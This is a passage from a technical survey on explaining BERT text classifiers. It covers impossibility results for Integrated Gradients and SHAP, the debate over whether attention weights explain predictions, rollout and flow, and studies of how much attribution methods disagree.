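*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that complete scores can be useless for a common purpose, predicting whether a small increase in one feature would raise or lower the output. Suppose a user makes this prediction from the scores alone, with a rule such as "a positive score means the output rises". The rule has one worst-case accuracy across models whose output rises and another across models whose output falls. For any complete and linear method, and whatever the rule, these two accuracies add up to at most 1, which a coin flip already achieves with 0.5 for each.

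"Linear" here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear. The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously within a neighbourhood of its actual value, that the reference lies at least partly outside this neighbourhood, and that the class of models is flexible enough to include simple functions made of straight pieces. Neural networks of moderate size meet the last condition.

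The proof can be illustrated with one feature t, whose reference value is 0 and actual value is 1. One model outputs t. Another rises from 0 to 1.2 at t = 0.8, then falls to 1 at t = 1. Both outputs change from 0 to 1, so completeness requires a score of 1 in both cases, but near t = 1 the first model is rising and the second is falling. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any score and any behaviour near the input. In F, too, Integrated Gradients gives "good" +0.5, although the slope at "not good" is −1. An ordinary gradient gives the correct direction for small enough changes because it is computed only at the actual input.

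The theorem is about the worst case, so the researchers also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They used each method to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images no method clearly beat chance.

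None of the experiments used text, and the theorem doesn't show that Integrated Gradients or SHAP scores for a BERT classifier are meaningless. It concerns small changes to a continuous feature. SHAP for text treats a word as either present or absent, so the word can't change by a small amount. Bilodeau and colleagues say that their proof extends to discrete features with more than a few values, which excludes features with only two. The theorem does cover Integrated Gradients on embeddings, which are continuous, but few users want to know what would happen if one coordinate of the embedding of "good" rose by 0.01. If they want to know how the output differs from the output for the reference, the scores add up to that difference by the definition of completeness, but it is uncertain how much of it should be assigned to each word.

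*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that assigning one score per feature fails even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, not only for highly nonlinear models, where failure is unsurprising. It proposes scoring groups of features instead, which in text could mean giving the phrase "not good" a single score. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. Here, "complete" describes the ranking, not a sum of scores.

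Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then answering it by testing the model directly. This can take many runs for continuous features. In one of their examples, testing ten features for small effects takes about 20,000 runs. Words often need fewer, since testing the effect of deleting one word takes a single extra run.

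## Reading the model's attention weights

BERT computes attention weights every time it classifies a text. The weights determine how much information each token's vector takes from the other tokens, so a user can highlight the tokens with the largest weights and present them as the reason for the prediction. This looks simpler than the other methods, but BERT has many sets of weights, and researchers have argued since 2019 about whether they explain predictions at all.

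### The case for attention

Attention weights are numbers that the classifier itself used on the actual text, so reading them requires no altered copies of the text, reference input or random sampling. By contrast, LIME fits a second model, and Integrated Gradients evaluates BERT at points that correspond to no text. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), which is about image classifiers, defends attention on the grounds that the weights govern how information reaches the [CLS] vector that the classifier uses.

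The weights also cost almost nothing, because the forward pass that produces the prediction has already computed them. (Some fast implementations of attention never store the full matrices, so the user has to switch to a slower one.)

The weights show where a vector's information came from. Attention first became popular in machine translation. Bastings and Filippova note that the weights of an early translation network often linked a word to its translation. A reader could check those links against a dictionary, but there is no comparable check for sentiment classification.

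### From 144 matrices to one score per token

In each attention head, every token has a query q, a key k and a value, which the head computes from the token's current vector x with learned matrices. The weight that token i gives to token j, and the vector y that the head produces for token i, are

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp\bigl(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{64}\bigr)}{\sum_m \exp\bigl(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{64}\bigr)},\qquad y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j).$$

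The weight is large when token i's query and token j's key point in similar directions. The number 64 is the dimension of a query in BERT-base, and f(xⱼ) is token j's value multiplied by the head's output matrix.

BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so it produces 144 matrices of attention weights. For a text of 50 tokens, each matrix has 2,500 entries, so a method that explains a prediction with one score per token has to reduce 360,000 weights to 50 scores.

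The most common shortcut is to read only the last layer's [CLS] rows of attention weights, one from each of the 12 heads. Only the final [CLS] vector reaches the classifier, so the other rows in that layer don't affect the prediction. Users then combine the heads by taking each token's average or maximum weight. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) warn in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* that these two methods can lead to very different explanations. Suppose one head gives "good" a weight of 0.9 and the other eleven give it 0.02, while all twelve give "film" 0.2. The maximum ranks "good" above "film" (0.9 to 0.2), but the average ranks it below (0.09 to 0.2).

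A more serious problem is that the last layer attends to vectors that eleven earlier layers have already mixed, not to individual words. By then, the vector at the position of "film" may carry much of the information about "good", and [CLS] may have collected the information used for classification several layers earlier.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways of tracing attention back to the input tokens. Both start by averaging the heads in each layer. Both also allow for the residual connection, the step in which a layer adds its result to the token's existing vector. If W is a layer's averaged attention matrix and I is the identity matrix, they use

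$$A=0.5\,W+0.5\,I .$$

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices together, layer by layer. The example below uses a two-layer model and two tokens, [CLS] and "good". Each row belongs to the token that receives information and lists its weights on [CLS] and "good", in that order.

| | Layer 1: W | Layer 1: A | Layer 2: W | Layer 2: A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.95, 0.05 |
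| "good" | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.75 |

Information can travel from the input "good" to the final [CLS] vector along two paths. It can move to [CLS] in layer 1 and stay there in layer 2, which contributes 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38. Or it can stay at the position of "good" in layer 1 and move to [CLS] in layer 2, which contributes 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. The rollout score of "good" is the sum, 0.415, and the score of [CLS] is 0.585. The last layer's raw weight on "good" is only 0.1 because information from "good" had already moved to [CLS] in layer 1. Without the residual term, the product of the two W matrices would give "good" a much higher score of 0.76.

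Attention flow treats the same numbers as pipe capacities and calculates how much could flow from an input token to the final [CLS] vector. The narrowest pipe limits each path. The two paths from "good" carry 0.4 and 0.05, so its score is 0.45. The two from [CLS] carry 0.6 and 0.05, so its score is 0.65. The scores add up to 1.1 because the method calculates each token's flow as if no other token were using the pipes.

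Flow is much slower to compute. Abnar and Zuidema say the computation grows with the fourth power of the text's length, so doubling the length multiplies it by 16. *AtMan* (2023) rules out flow for large language models and notes that researchers had already had difficulty using it on BERT.

Abnar and Zuidema tested the scores on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural, as in "the key to the cabinets". They compared attention with gradients and with a form of leave-one-out that replaces each token in turn with an "unknown" token. They repeated the gradient comparison on 100 film-review sentences with a fine-tuned DistilBERT. The table shows Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

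| Last-layer scores | Verb task, leave-one-out | Verb task, gradients | DistilBERT, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Flow | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

On the verb task, tracing attention back to the input clearly helped. Raw attention in the first layer, where the vectors still correspond to single tokens, had a correlation of 0.69 with leave-one-out scores, which supports the idea that mixing makes attention in later layers less reliable as an explanation. On DistilBERT the improvement almost disappears. Gradients have faults too, so a low correlation with them doesn't prove that rollout is wrong there, but we can't assume that the small model's good results hold for a BERT classifier.

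Rollout also makes strong simplifications. It gives the residual connection half the weight in every layer, regardless of the sizes of the two vectors that BERT adds, and it skips LayerNorm and the feed-forward network. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), a study of transformers that predict a number, therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention routes information, not of how the hidden vectors change. Rollout never uses the logit, so a user who asks why a review is "positive" and then why it isn't "negative" gets the same scores both times.

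### Values, signs and two repairs

Each term in the head's sum is α multiplied by f(x), so the weight alone doesn't determine the term. For example, suppose a toy classifier has a single head, f(x) has two coordinates, and the logit for "positive" is the first coordinate of the head's output for [CLS].

| Token | Weight α | f(x) | Length of αf(x) | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
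| [SEP] | 0.5 | (0.1, 0) | 0.05 | +0.05 |
| charming | 0.2 | (2, 0) | 0.40 | +0.40 |
| dull | 0.1 | (−5, 0) | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| film | 0.2 | (0, 3) | 0.60 | 0 |

"Dull" affects the logit more than any other token but has the smallest attention weight, while [SEP] has the largest. "Dull" also lowers the logit, which attention weights cannot show because they are all positive.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed replacing the attention weight α with the length of αf(x), where f(x) is the transformed input vector that α multiplies. They tested this on a pre-trained BERT-base with 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had found that [SEP], commas and full stops get very large attention weights, but that changing the weights on [SEP] hardly affects BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues could explain both findings. The rank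 correlation between α and the length of f(x) was −0.69 for [SEP], compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Large weights on [SEP] therefore tended to go with short vectors, and little information passed. One interpretation is that a head attends to [SEP] when it has nothing useful to collect.

Rare words also had longer vectors than common ones. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with its vector length but only 0.06 with its attention weight. BERT evidently reduces the influence of words like "the" by shortening their vectors.

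The repair gets rid of [SEP] in the toy example, but it ranks "film" first even though "film" contributes nothing to the logit. A vector's length doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses its direction. Also, Kobayashi and colleagues studied a pre-trained BERT without a classifier, so their results don't show which words decide a label.

Gradient-weighted attention addresses this by multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of the logit with respect to that weight. In the toy example, the gradient for each token is the first coordinate of f(x), so the products equal the values in the last column. In a deep network, the gradient is only a local slope, so it has the saturation problems described for saliency.

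A widely used version comes from *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021). It combines gradient weighting with something close to rollout. As *DEX-AR* (2026) writes it out, one starts with the identity matrix R and updates it at each layer:

$$R\leftarrow R+\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_h A_h\odot\frac{\partial z}{\partial A_h}\Bigr)R .$$

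A_h is the attention matrix of head h, z is the logit, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The [CLS] row of the final R holds the scores. Unlike rollout's scores, these depend on the class, and a head that doesn't affect the logit gets no weight. But the ReLU sets negative entries to zero, so "dull" would score 0 in an explanation of "positive". A user would have to explain the logit for "negative" separately to find the word.

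Other researchers have changed the classifier instead of the scores. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists proposals to guide attention during training, make it sparse, or add word-level training objectives. These changes may give better explanations of the new model, but they can't explain a BERT classifier already in use.

### "Attention is not explanation"

The dispute began before most of these repairs existed. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of importance, and that different weights should lead to different predictions.

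Their main models were BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions. A single attention layer then averages the resulting vectors for the classifier. For comparison, they trained simpler models in which each word's vector depends on that word alone. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, another rank correlation from −1 to 1. The table gives the average tau for each of the two classes in five of their tasks.

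| Task | BiLSTM, gradients | BiLSTM, leave-one-out | Simple model, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST film reviews | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| World or business news | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.35, 0.32 | 0.77, 0.75 |
| Diabetes in patient records | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |

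Attention agreed well with gradients in the simple models, which do not mix the vectors, and much less well in the models that do. This difference is evidence against the view that many unimportant words merely add noise to the correlation, since that noise would affect both kinds of model. Gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other better than either did with attention.

Jain and Wallace then kept the BiLSTM's vectors and replaced its attention weights. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste", but other weights that highlighted "was" gave the same output, 0.01. Shuffling that review's weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006. For many texts in every dataset, they found very different weights that changed the prediction only slightly. The records of patients with diabetes were an exception, because a few words in them are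 strong evidence and moving attention away from those words changed the prediction.

Jain and Wallace concluded that one can't say the model made a prediction because it attended to particular words. They also conceded that gradients and leave-one-out are not ground truth, and that the model's attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the alternative weights.

### What a counterexample proves

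Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but criticized the alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention with parameters learned together with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace chose new weights freely for each text. For an average IMDB review of 179 tokens, they could adjust 179 numbers to reproduce a single output, so it isn't surprising that they succeeded. Moreover, a second explanation doesn't make the first one false, so attention may still offer one explanation among several.

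They proposed stricter tests, again with BiLSTMs. One was to fix all attention weights at the same value and retrain the model. If the model performs as well as before, it didn't need attention, so its weights can't show whether attention explains predictions. This ruled out the two news and newsgroup tasks, where the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell by less than 0.01.

In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave attention weights from different sources to a simple network that looks at each word separately. If the BiLSTM's weights mark important words, they should help this network too. They also trained a rival BiLSTM to match the original's predictions with attention weights as different as possible, and tested its weights in the same way. The scores below are F1.

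| Task | BiLSTM | BiLSTM, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, own weights | Simple network, BiLSTM's weights | Simple network, rival's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

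The simple network did better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the BiLSTM's weights were not arbitrary. The rival's weights were much worse on three of the four tasks. These results show that the BiLSTM's weights pick out words that are useful for the task. They are weaker evidence that the BiLSTM itself relied on those words, which faithfulness requires.

The rival models also partly support Jain and Wallace. On IMDB, one matched the original's F1 score and differed from its probabilities by 0.014 on average, but their attention weights diverged by 0.405 on a scale that ends at 0.69. So two models can behave almost identically and have very different attention weights. Someone who requires implementation invariance would reject attention for that reason, but the defence of DeepLIFT applies here too, because the two networks compute their outputs differently.

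Both papers agree that attention in these models doesn't give the one true reason for a prediction. They disagree about whether this makes attention useless as an explanation, and Wiegreffe and Pinter's answer depends on whether the user wants a faithful explanation or only a plausible one.

### Removing what the model attends to

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, held attention to a lower standard. They tested only whether the weights show which vectors matter to the layers above, leaving aside the original words. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and ran those layers with the new weights. Their classifiers sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating.

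Removing the vector with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. When removing the random vector had more effect, the two vectors' weights tended to be close. But in 84% to 90% of texts, neither removal changed the predicted class, even though these models attended to sentences and a typical text had no more than about sixteen.

They then removed vectors one at a time until the prediction changed. If attention ranks importance correctly, removing the vectors with the highest attention first should change the prediction after few removals. They compared this order with one based on the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight. Sixteen of the models used vectors that mixed information from several words. In ten of these, the gradient order needed fewer removals for more than half of the texts. In all 16, it needed fewer removals than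 the attention order at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

The amount of mixing again mattered. Predictions changed after fewer removals when each vector covered only a few neighbouring words, and after still fewer when it covered one word. With one word per vector, attention ranked the vectors about as well as gradients did, or better.

### Why use attention when gradients are available?

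Researchers had been asking whether attention shows which input words matter most to a prediction, usually to help a model's developer. Bastings and Filippova thought this dispute had missed the obvious question of why one wouldn't simply use the gradients that Jain and Wallace had used to judge attention. Gradient methods, LRP and leave-one-out exist to identify the words that matter most. They follow the computation from the input to the output, while an attention weight describes one point along the way.

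Attention's only remaining advantages are convenience and speed, and a gradient adds only one backward pass. Their argument is convincing for the goal they specify, but less so as a recommendation of any particular gradient method for BERT, because LayerNorm cancels gradient × input and saliency has no sign. They also allow that attention may be useful for other purposes, such as studying what individual heads do. Lopardo and colleagues cite earlier findings that BERT's heads reflect grammatical structure, but these describe the model in general and don't explain why it assigned a particular label.

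### How much of this applies to BERT

Nearly all the numbers in the dispute come from recurrent or convolutional networks with one or two attention layers near the output. Serrano and Smith list multi-head attention and self-attention among the kinds they didn't test. This gap matters because a BiLSTM mixes information between words before attention begins, so equal attention weights may do little harm, whereas BERT moves information between tokens only through attention. Changing the weights in BERT's third layer also changes all the vectors above it, and therefore the attention weights in the next nine layers.

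The argument about mixing also applies to BERT, and is stronger there because eleven layers of mixing precede the last one. The low correlations for DistilBERT fit this explanation.

Alternative weights exist in BERT too, as simple algebra shows. A head's value vectors have 64 coordinates, so a change in the weights must satisfy 64 equations to leave the head's output for [CLS] unchanged, plus one more to keep the weights adding up to 1. With 66 or more tokens, there are more weights than equations, so every head has other weights for [CLS] that produce exactly the same output. *Order in the Court* mentions a fix by Brunner and colleagues that subtracts this ineffective part of the weights. But Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply applies here as well, since BERT's parameters produced one particular set of weights and the others are hypothetical.

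### Is attention flow a Shapley value?

In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) tried to give attention the theoretical backing that SHAP has. They first proved that raw attention weights are not Shapley values for any game, except when all tokens receive equal attention. Shapley values must add up to the whole payoff, so the payoff would have to be the total attention. But each token's outgoing weights sum to 1, so every token contributes the same amount to that total, however much attention it receives. Rollout values are not Shapley values either, for similar reasons, and leave-one-out values almost never are.

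They then argued that attention flow does qualify as a Shapley value if the players are tokens in the same layer and the payoff is the total flow through the network. Tokens in the same layer are not connected to each other, so blocking one should leave the flow through the others unchanged.

Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, pointed out that this step is wrong, because tokens in one layer can compete for capacity in later layers. In the earlier two-token example, "good" alone can send 0.45 to the final [CLS] vector and the input [CLS] alone can send 0.65, but together they can send only 1, the total capacity of the last layer. So "good" adds 0.45 if it is added first and 0.35 if it is added second. Its Shapley value in this game is the average, 0.40, not its flow of 0.45.

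Metzger and colleagues instead define the payoff as the sum of the flows computed separately for each token. Each flow is then a Shapley value, but they call this result trivial because each token's contribution to the sum is its own flow. Under either definition, the payoff is an amount of attention, not the logit. So even a correct proof would not make attention flow equivalent to SHAP, whose scores add up to a change in the model's output.

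### Attention, gradients and LIME in one formula

Lopardo and colleagues made the comparison exact for a small classifier with one attention layer, no residual connections and a linear output. For a single head with output weights w, its logit is the sum of αₜ(w·vₜ) over all tokens t, where vₜ is the token's value vector. The gradient with respect to the token's embedding eₜ is

$$\nabla_{e_t}f=\alpha_t\,W_v^{\top}w+\frac{\alpha_t}{\sqrt d}\;w\cdot\bigl(v_t-\bar v\bigr)\,W_k^{\top}q .$$

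W_v and W_k are the matrices that produce values and keys, q is the query of [CLS], d is its dimension, and v̄ is the attention-weighted average of all the values. The first term is the effect of changing the token's value while its attention weight stays fixed. The second is the effect of changing that weight, which matters only if the token's value differs from v̄ in a way that affects the logit.

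For LIME with a wide kernel and a long text of distinct words, they derived

$$\beta_t\approx\tfrac{3}{2}\;w\cdot\bigl(\alpha_t v_t-\alpha'_t v'_t\bigr),$$

where α′ and v′ belong to the "unknown" token that replaces the word. LIME thus compares what the word contributes with what its replacement would contribute in the same position.

Both formulas contain αₜ, so they should correlate somewhat with attention. But both also contain w, which doesn't affect the attention weights. If w·vₜ is zero, the token has no direct effect on the logit, however large its attention weight. If w·vₜ is negative, more attention to the token lowers the logit. In one of their examples, every method gave "questionable" a high score, but only LIME and gradient × input marked it as negative, and attention ranked "popular" above it.

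Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME offer more insight than attention weights alone. Their proof supports this for their own model but doesn't extend to BERT, which has residual connections, nonlinear steps and twelve layers in which approximation errors could build up. They also trained a classifier with six layers and six heads, which labelled 82% of IMDB reviews correctly. On one negative review, LIME's scores had a correlation of −0.42 with the average attention in the first layer, and 0.67 when the signs of the scores were ignored. Attention therefore roughly indicated the size of a word's effect but not its direction, which fits the formulas, though a single review can't show how typical this is.

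### Work since 2025

Much recent work on attention-based explanations is outside text classification. *DEX-AR* explains models that generate text about images, and *GRAF-VLA* (2026) explains models that control robots. *GRAF-VLA* describes a progression from raw attention to rollout, then to gradient weighting, and then to two newer methods, GMAR and GLIMPSE, which also weight heads by their gradients. These methods assume a stack of attention layers that runs once, as BERT's does, so one could apply them to a BERT classifier, but their results for images are weak evidence of how well they would work there.

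The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) repeats the main objections to raw attention and rollout, and favours relevance propagation methods such as LRP. Chefer, Gur and Wolf introduced such a method for transformers in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), and the method outperformed attention alone on images and on a text classification task.

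For BERT, the most relevant recent result comes from You et al., who found that LRP agreed best with leave-one-out on SST when it held the attention weights constant. The fixed weights then determine where the relevance goes, while the values and the output layer determine its size and sign.

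## How far the methods agree, and why they differ

These methods are likely to rank the words of a text differently, even when they explain the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use such methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to a prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. In a separate online study of 24 data scientists, in 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict.

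### Measuring agreement

The data scientists in the interviews compared explanations by their top features and by the order and signs of those features. All but one thought the sizes of the scores were not comparable, because LIME's scores are regression coefficients and SHAP's are Shapley values. Most studies therefore compare rankings or sets of top words.

Kendall's tau compares two rankings of the same n tokens by looking at every pair of tokens. If C is the number of pairs that both methods put in the same order, and D is the number that they put in opposite orders, then without ties

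$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose two methods score the text "a truly superb film" as follows.

| Token | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| truly | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| superb | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| film | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Four tokens make six pairs. Both methods rank "superb" above the other three tokens, so they agree on the order of three pairs. They disagree on the order of the remaining three, so tau is (3 − 3)/6 = 0.

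Top-k overlap compares only the k highest-scoring tokens from each method. Krishna and colleagues divide the number of shared tokens by k. The Jaccard index, also common, divides it by the number of tokens that appear in either set. If methods A and B both rank "superb" first, both measures give 1 for k = 1. If A ranks "truly" second and B ranks "a" second, then for k = 2 the shared fraction is 1/2 and the Jaccard index is 1/3. The reported agreement between the same two explanations therefore depends on both k and the measure.

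### Full rankings on DistilBERT and a BiLSTM

In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) extended their earlier paper, *Order in the Court*, with a large comparison based on Kendall's tau. For each of five datasets, they trained three DistilBERTs and three BiLSTMs from different random seeds, and explained 500 test inputs per model. IMDb and SST-2 contain film reviews. MNLI and SNLI contain pairs of sentences, and the model decides whether one follows from the other. Quora contains pairs of questions that may be duplicates. They took the methods from the Captum library, using [PAD] as the reference input where a method needed one and 1,000 altered copies of each input for LIME. "Attention" means rollout for DistilBERT and raw attention weights for the BiLSTM.

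The first number in each cell is the average tau for DistilBERT and the second is the average for the BiLSTM.

| Pair of methods | IMDb | SST-2 | MNLI | Quora | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, LIME | 0.13 / 0.20 | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.27 / 0.20 | 0.16 / 0.04 | 0.14 / 0.22 |
| Attention, Integrated Gradients | 0.18 / 0.22 | 0.05 / 0.11 | 0.19 / 0.25 | 0.06 / 0.01 | 0.16 / 0.26 |
| Attention, DeepLIFT | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.23 / 0.09 | 0.22 / 0.32 |
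| LIME, Integrated Gradients | 0.11 / 0.65 | 0.29 / 0.50 | 0.18 / 0.33 | 0.14 / 0.21 | 0.15 / 0.27 |
| LIME, DeepLIFT | 0.07 / 0.59 | 0.06 / 0.47 | 0.15 / 0.24 | 0.00 / 0.19 | 0.09 / 0.17 |
| Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | 0.14 / 0.73 | 0.05 / 0.87 | 0.22 / 0.50 | 0.06 / 0.29 | 0.10 / 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients, Grad-SHAP | 0.55 / 0.94 | 0.50 / 0.97 | 0.48 / 0.81 | 0.47 / 0.74 | 0.39 / 0.65 |
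| DeepLIFT, Deep-SHAP | 0.48 / 0.86 | 0.45 / 0.87 | 0.50 / 0.62 | 0.60 / 0.62 | 0.56 / 0.58 |
| Grad-SHAP, Deep-SHAP | 0.11 / 0.70 | 0.04 / 0.81 | 0.18 / 0.40 | 0.05 / 0.24 | 0.09 / 0.22 |

On DistilBERT, LIME and Integrated Gradients correlate at only 0.11 to 0.29, and rollout correlates with the other five methods at 0.05 to 0.27. Only methods that share most of their procedure reach about 0.5. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are both meant to approximate Shapley values, yet they correlate with each other at 0.04 to 0.18.

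On IMDb with DistilBERT, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT have a Kendall's tau of 0.14, which means they put 57% of token pairs in the same order. Unrelated rankings would agree on 50%. On the BiLSTM, the same two methods have a tau of 0.73, or 87% of pairs.

It is unclear how much of this fall is due to the transformer. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, also compared these two methods on IMDb with Captum. They got almost the same result for DistilBERT, 0.13, but only 0.28 for a BiLSTM of the same design. The two teams used different pre-trained word embeddings, among other things, so such details can evidently change the result a great deal. Captum may also contribute to the low values on DistilBERT, because it replaces some of DeepLIFT's rules with ordinary gradients inside a transformer.

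### Why full rankings exaggerate disagreement

Kendall's tau gives every pair of tokens the same weight, and most pairs in a review consist of two unimportant tokens. In a text of 50 tokens where five matter, 990 of the 1,225 pairs are of this kind. If two methods ranked the same five tokens at the top in the same order, but ranked the rest at random, tau would be about 235/1,225, or 0.19. This is higher than many of the DistilBERT values in the table.

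Real texts show the same effect. In one SST-2 sentence from Neely and colleagues, almost all the methods highlighted the word "technically" and the highlighted texts looked alike, but the average tau was 0.01.

Jukić and colleagues propose using Pearson's correlation instead, which compares the scores themselves. In their made-up example, "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great", two methods give "great" by far the highest score but rank the other six tokens in opposite orders. Tau is −0.43 and Pearson's correlation is 0.99. On DistilBERT, averaged over all pairs of the four methods they tested, tau was 0.15 to 0.18 on the four datasets and Pearson's correlation was 0.28 to 0.36.

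They take the higher numbers as a better estimate of agreement, but the two measures have different scales. For two normally distributed variables with Pearson correlation r, tau equals (2/π) arcsin r, so a Pearson correlation of 0.35 corresponds to a tau of 0.23. Attribution scores are not normally distributed, but the formula suggests that much of the increase comes from the change of scale. Agreement on DistilBERT is weak even by Pearson correlation.

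### Agreement on the top words

If the methods disagreed only about unimportant words, they would agree well on the top few tokens. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens tested this in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023), using a DistilBERT trained on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which people have marked the important words. They compared Partition SHAP, LIME, saliency, gradient × input and two versions of Integrated Gradients, with and without the final multiplication by the input. Their agreement score for a pair of methods is (1 + J)/2, where J is the Jaccard index of the two methods' top tokens, so it runs from 0.5 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets.

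Partition SHAP and LIME agreed most, especially when k was small. The pairs that included gradient × input or Integrated Gradients without the multiplication agreed least. For most pairs, agreement rose with k. Some of this rise is automatic, since any two methods agree completely once k equals the number of tokens. A study with k = 10 on short sentences can therefore report much higher agreement than one with k = 3, even if the explanations are equally similar.

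The best k also differs between texts. People marked about four words per sentence pair on average, with a standard deviation of three. Kamp and colleagues therefore let k vary by selecting every token whose score is above the text's average and higher than both its neighbours' scores. This selected an average of 4.5 tokens for Partition SHAP and 7.3 for Integrated Gradients. Compared with a fixed k of 4, it raised the agreement of gradient × input and Integrated Gradients with the other methods by at most 0.02.

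In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024), the same three researchers asked whether methods pick different words from the same phrase. In one sentence pair about shipyard workers, no two methods chose the same top four tokens, but most highlighted at least one word in "are standing" and one in "are unloading". They then examined 1,963 two-word phrases, such as "the ships", in which several methods had highlighted something. Saliency picked the noun in 99% of them, but in almost half of those cases gradient × input picked the determiner, such as "the".

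When the researchers counted phrases instead of tokens, the average agreement score rose from 0.61 to 0.69. They compared these scores with random baselines of 0.54 for tokens and 0.57 for phrases, and concluded that the methods agree better on phrases. But these baselines assumed four highlighted tokens per text, and the adjustable k often selected more. The researchers also report a stricter baseline, which shuffles each method's own scores before the same rule selects the tokens. This baseline averages about 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for phrases, so the methods beat chance by about 0.03 in both cases. The preference for nouns or determiners is real, but most of the higher phrase-level score seems to come from highlighting more of the text.

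Measuring agreement by phrase can also hide an important difference. If one method highlights "not" and another highlights "good", they count as agreeing on the phrase "not good", but a reader who sees only "good" highlighted will misunderstand the classifier.

Results are similar for longer texts. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) compared the top 20 tokens from five methods on medical abstracts. SHAP and LIME had an average Jaccard index of 0.31, meaning they shared nine or ten of the 20 tokens. SHAP and gradient-weighted attention had an index of 0.19, or six to seven shared tokens. Two random selections of 20 tokens from a 200-token abstract would share two on average. The methods therefore agree far more than chance but still differ on at least half of their top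 tokens.

In *Supplementary Material for Many Faces of Feature Importance*, Lai, Cai and Tan compared attention, LIME and SHAP on BERT and two simpler kinds of model. The methods agreed less on BERT than on the simpler models, and generally less on longer texts. The drop on longer texts is partly due to comparing a fixed number of top features, because the overlap expected by chance shrinks as texts get longer. The BERT attention scores also need caution, because Lai and colleagues took them from the final [SEP] token, whereas BERT classifiers normally use [CLS].

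### Is agreement a test of faithfulness?

Jain and Wallace argued that faithful attention weights should agree with other importance measures, and several later papers used higher agreement as evidence for a new method. Neely and colleagues advise against this. If established methods barely agree with one another on a transformer, there is no reason to demand that attention agree with them. Similar explanations can also have uncorrelated rankings, as the "technically" example shows. Finally, comparing methods by agreement assumes that there is one ideal ranking, which Neely and colleagues doubt.

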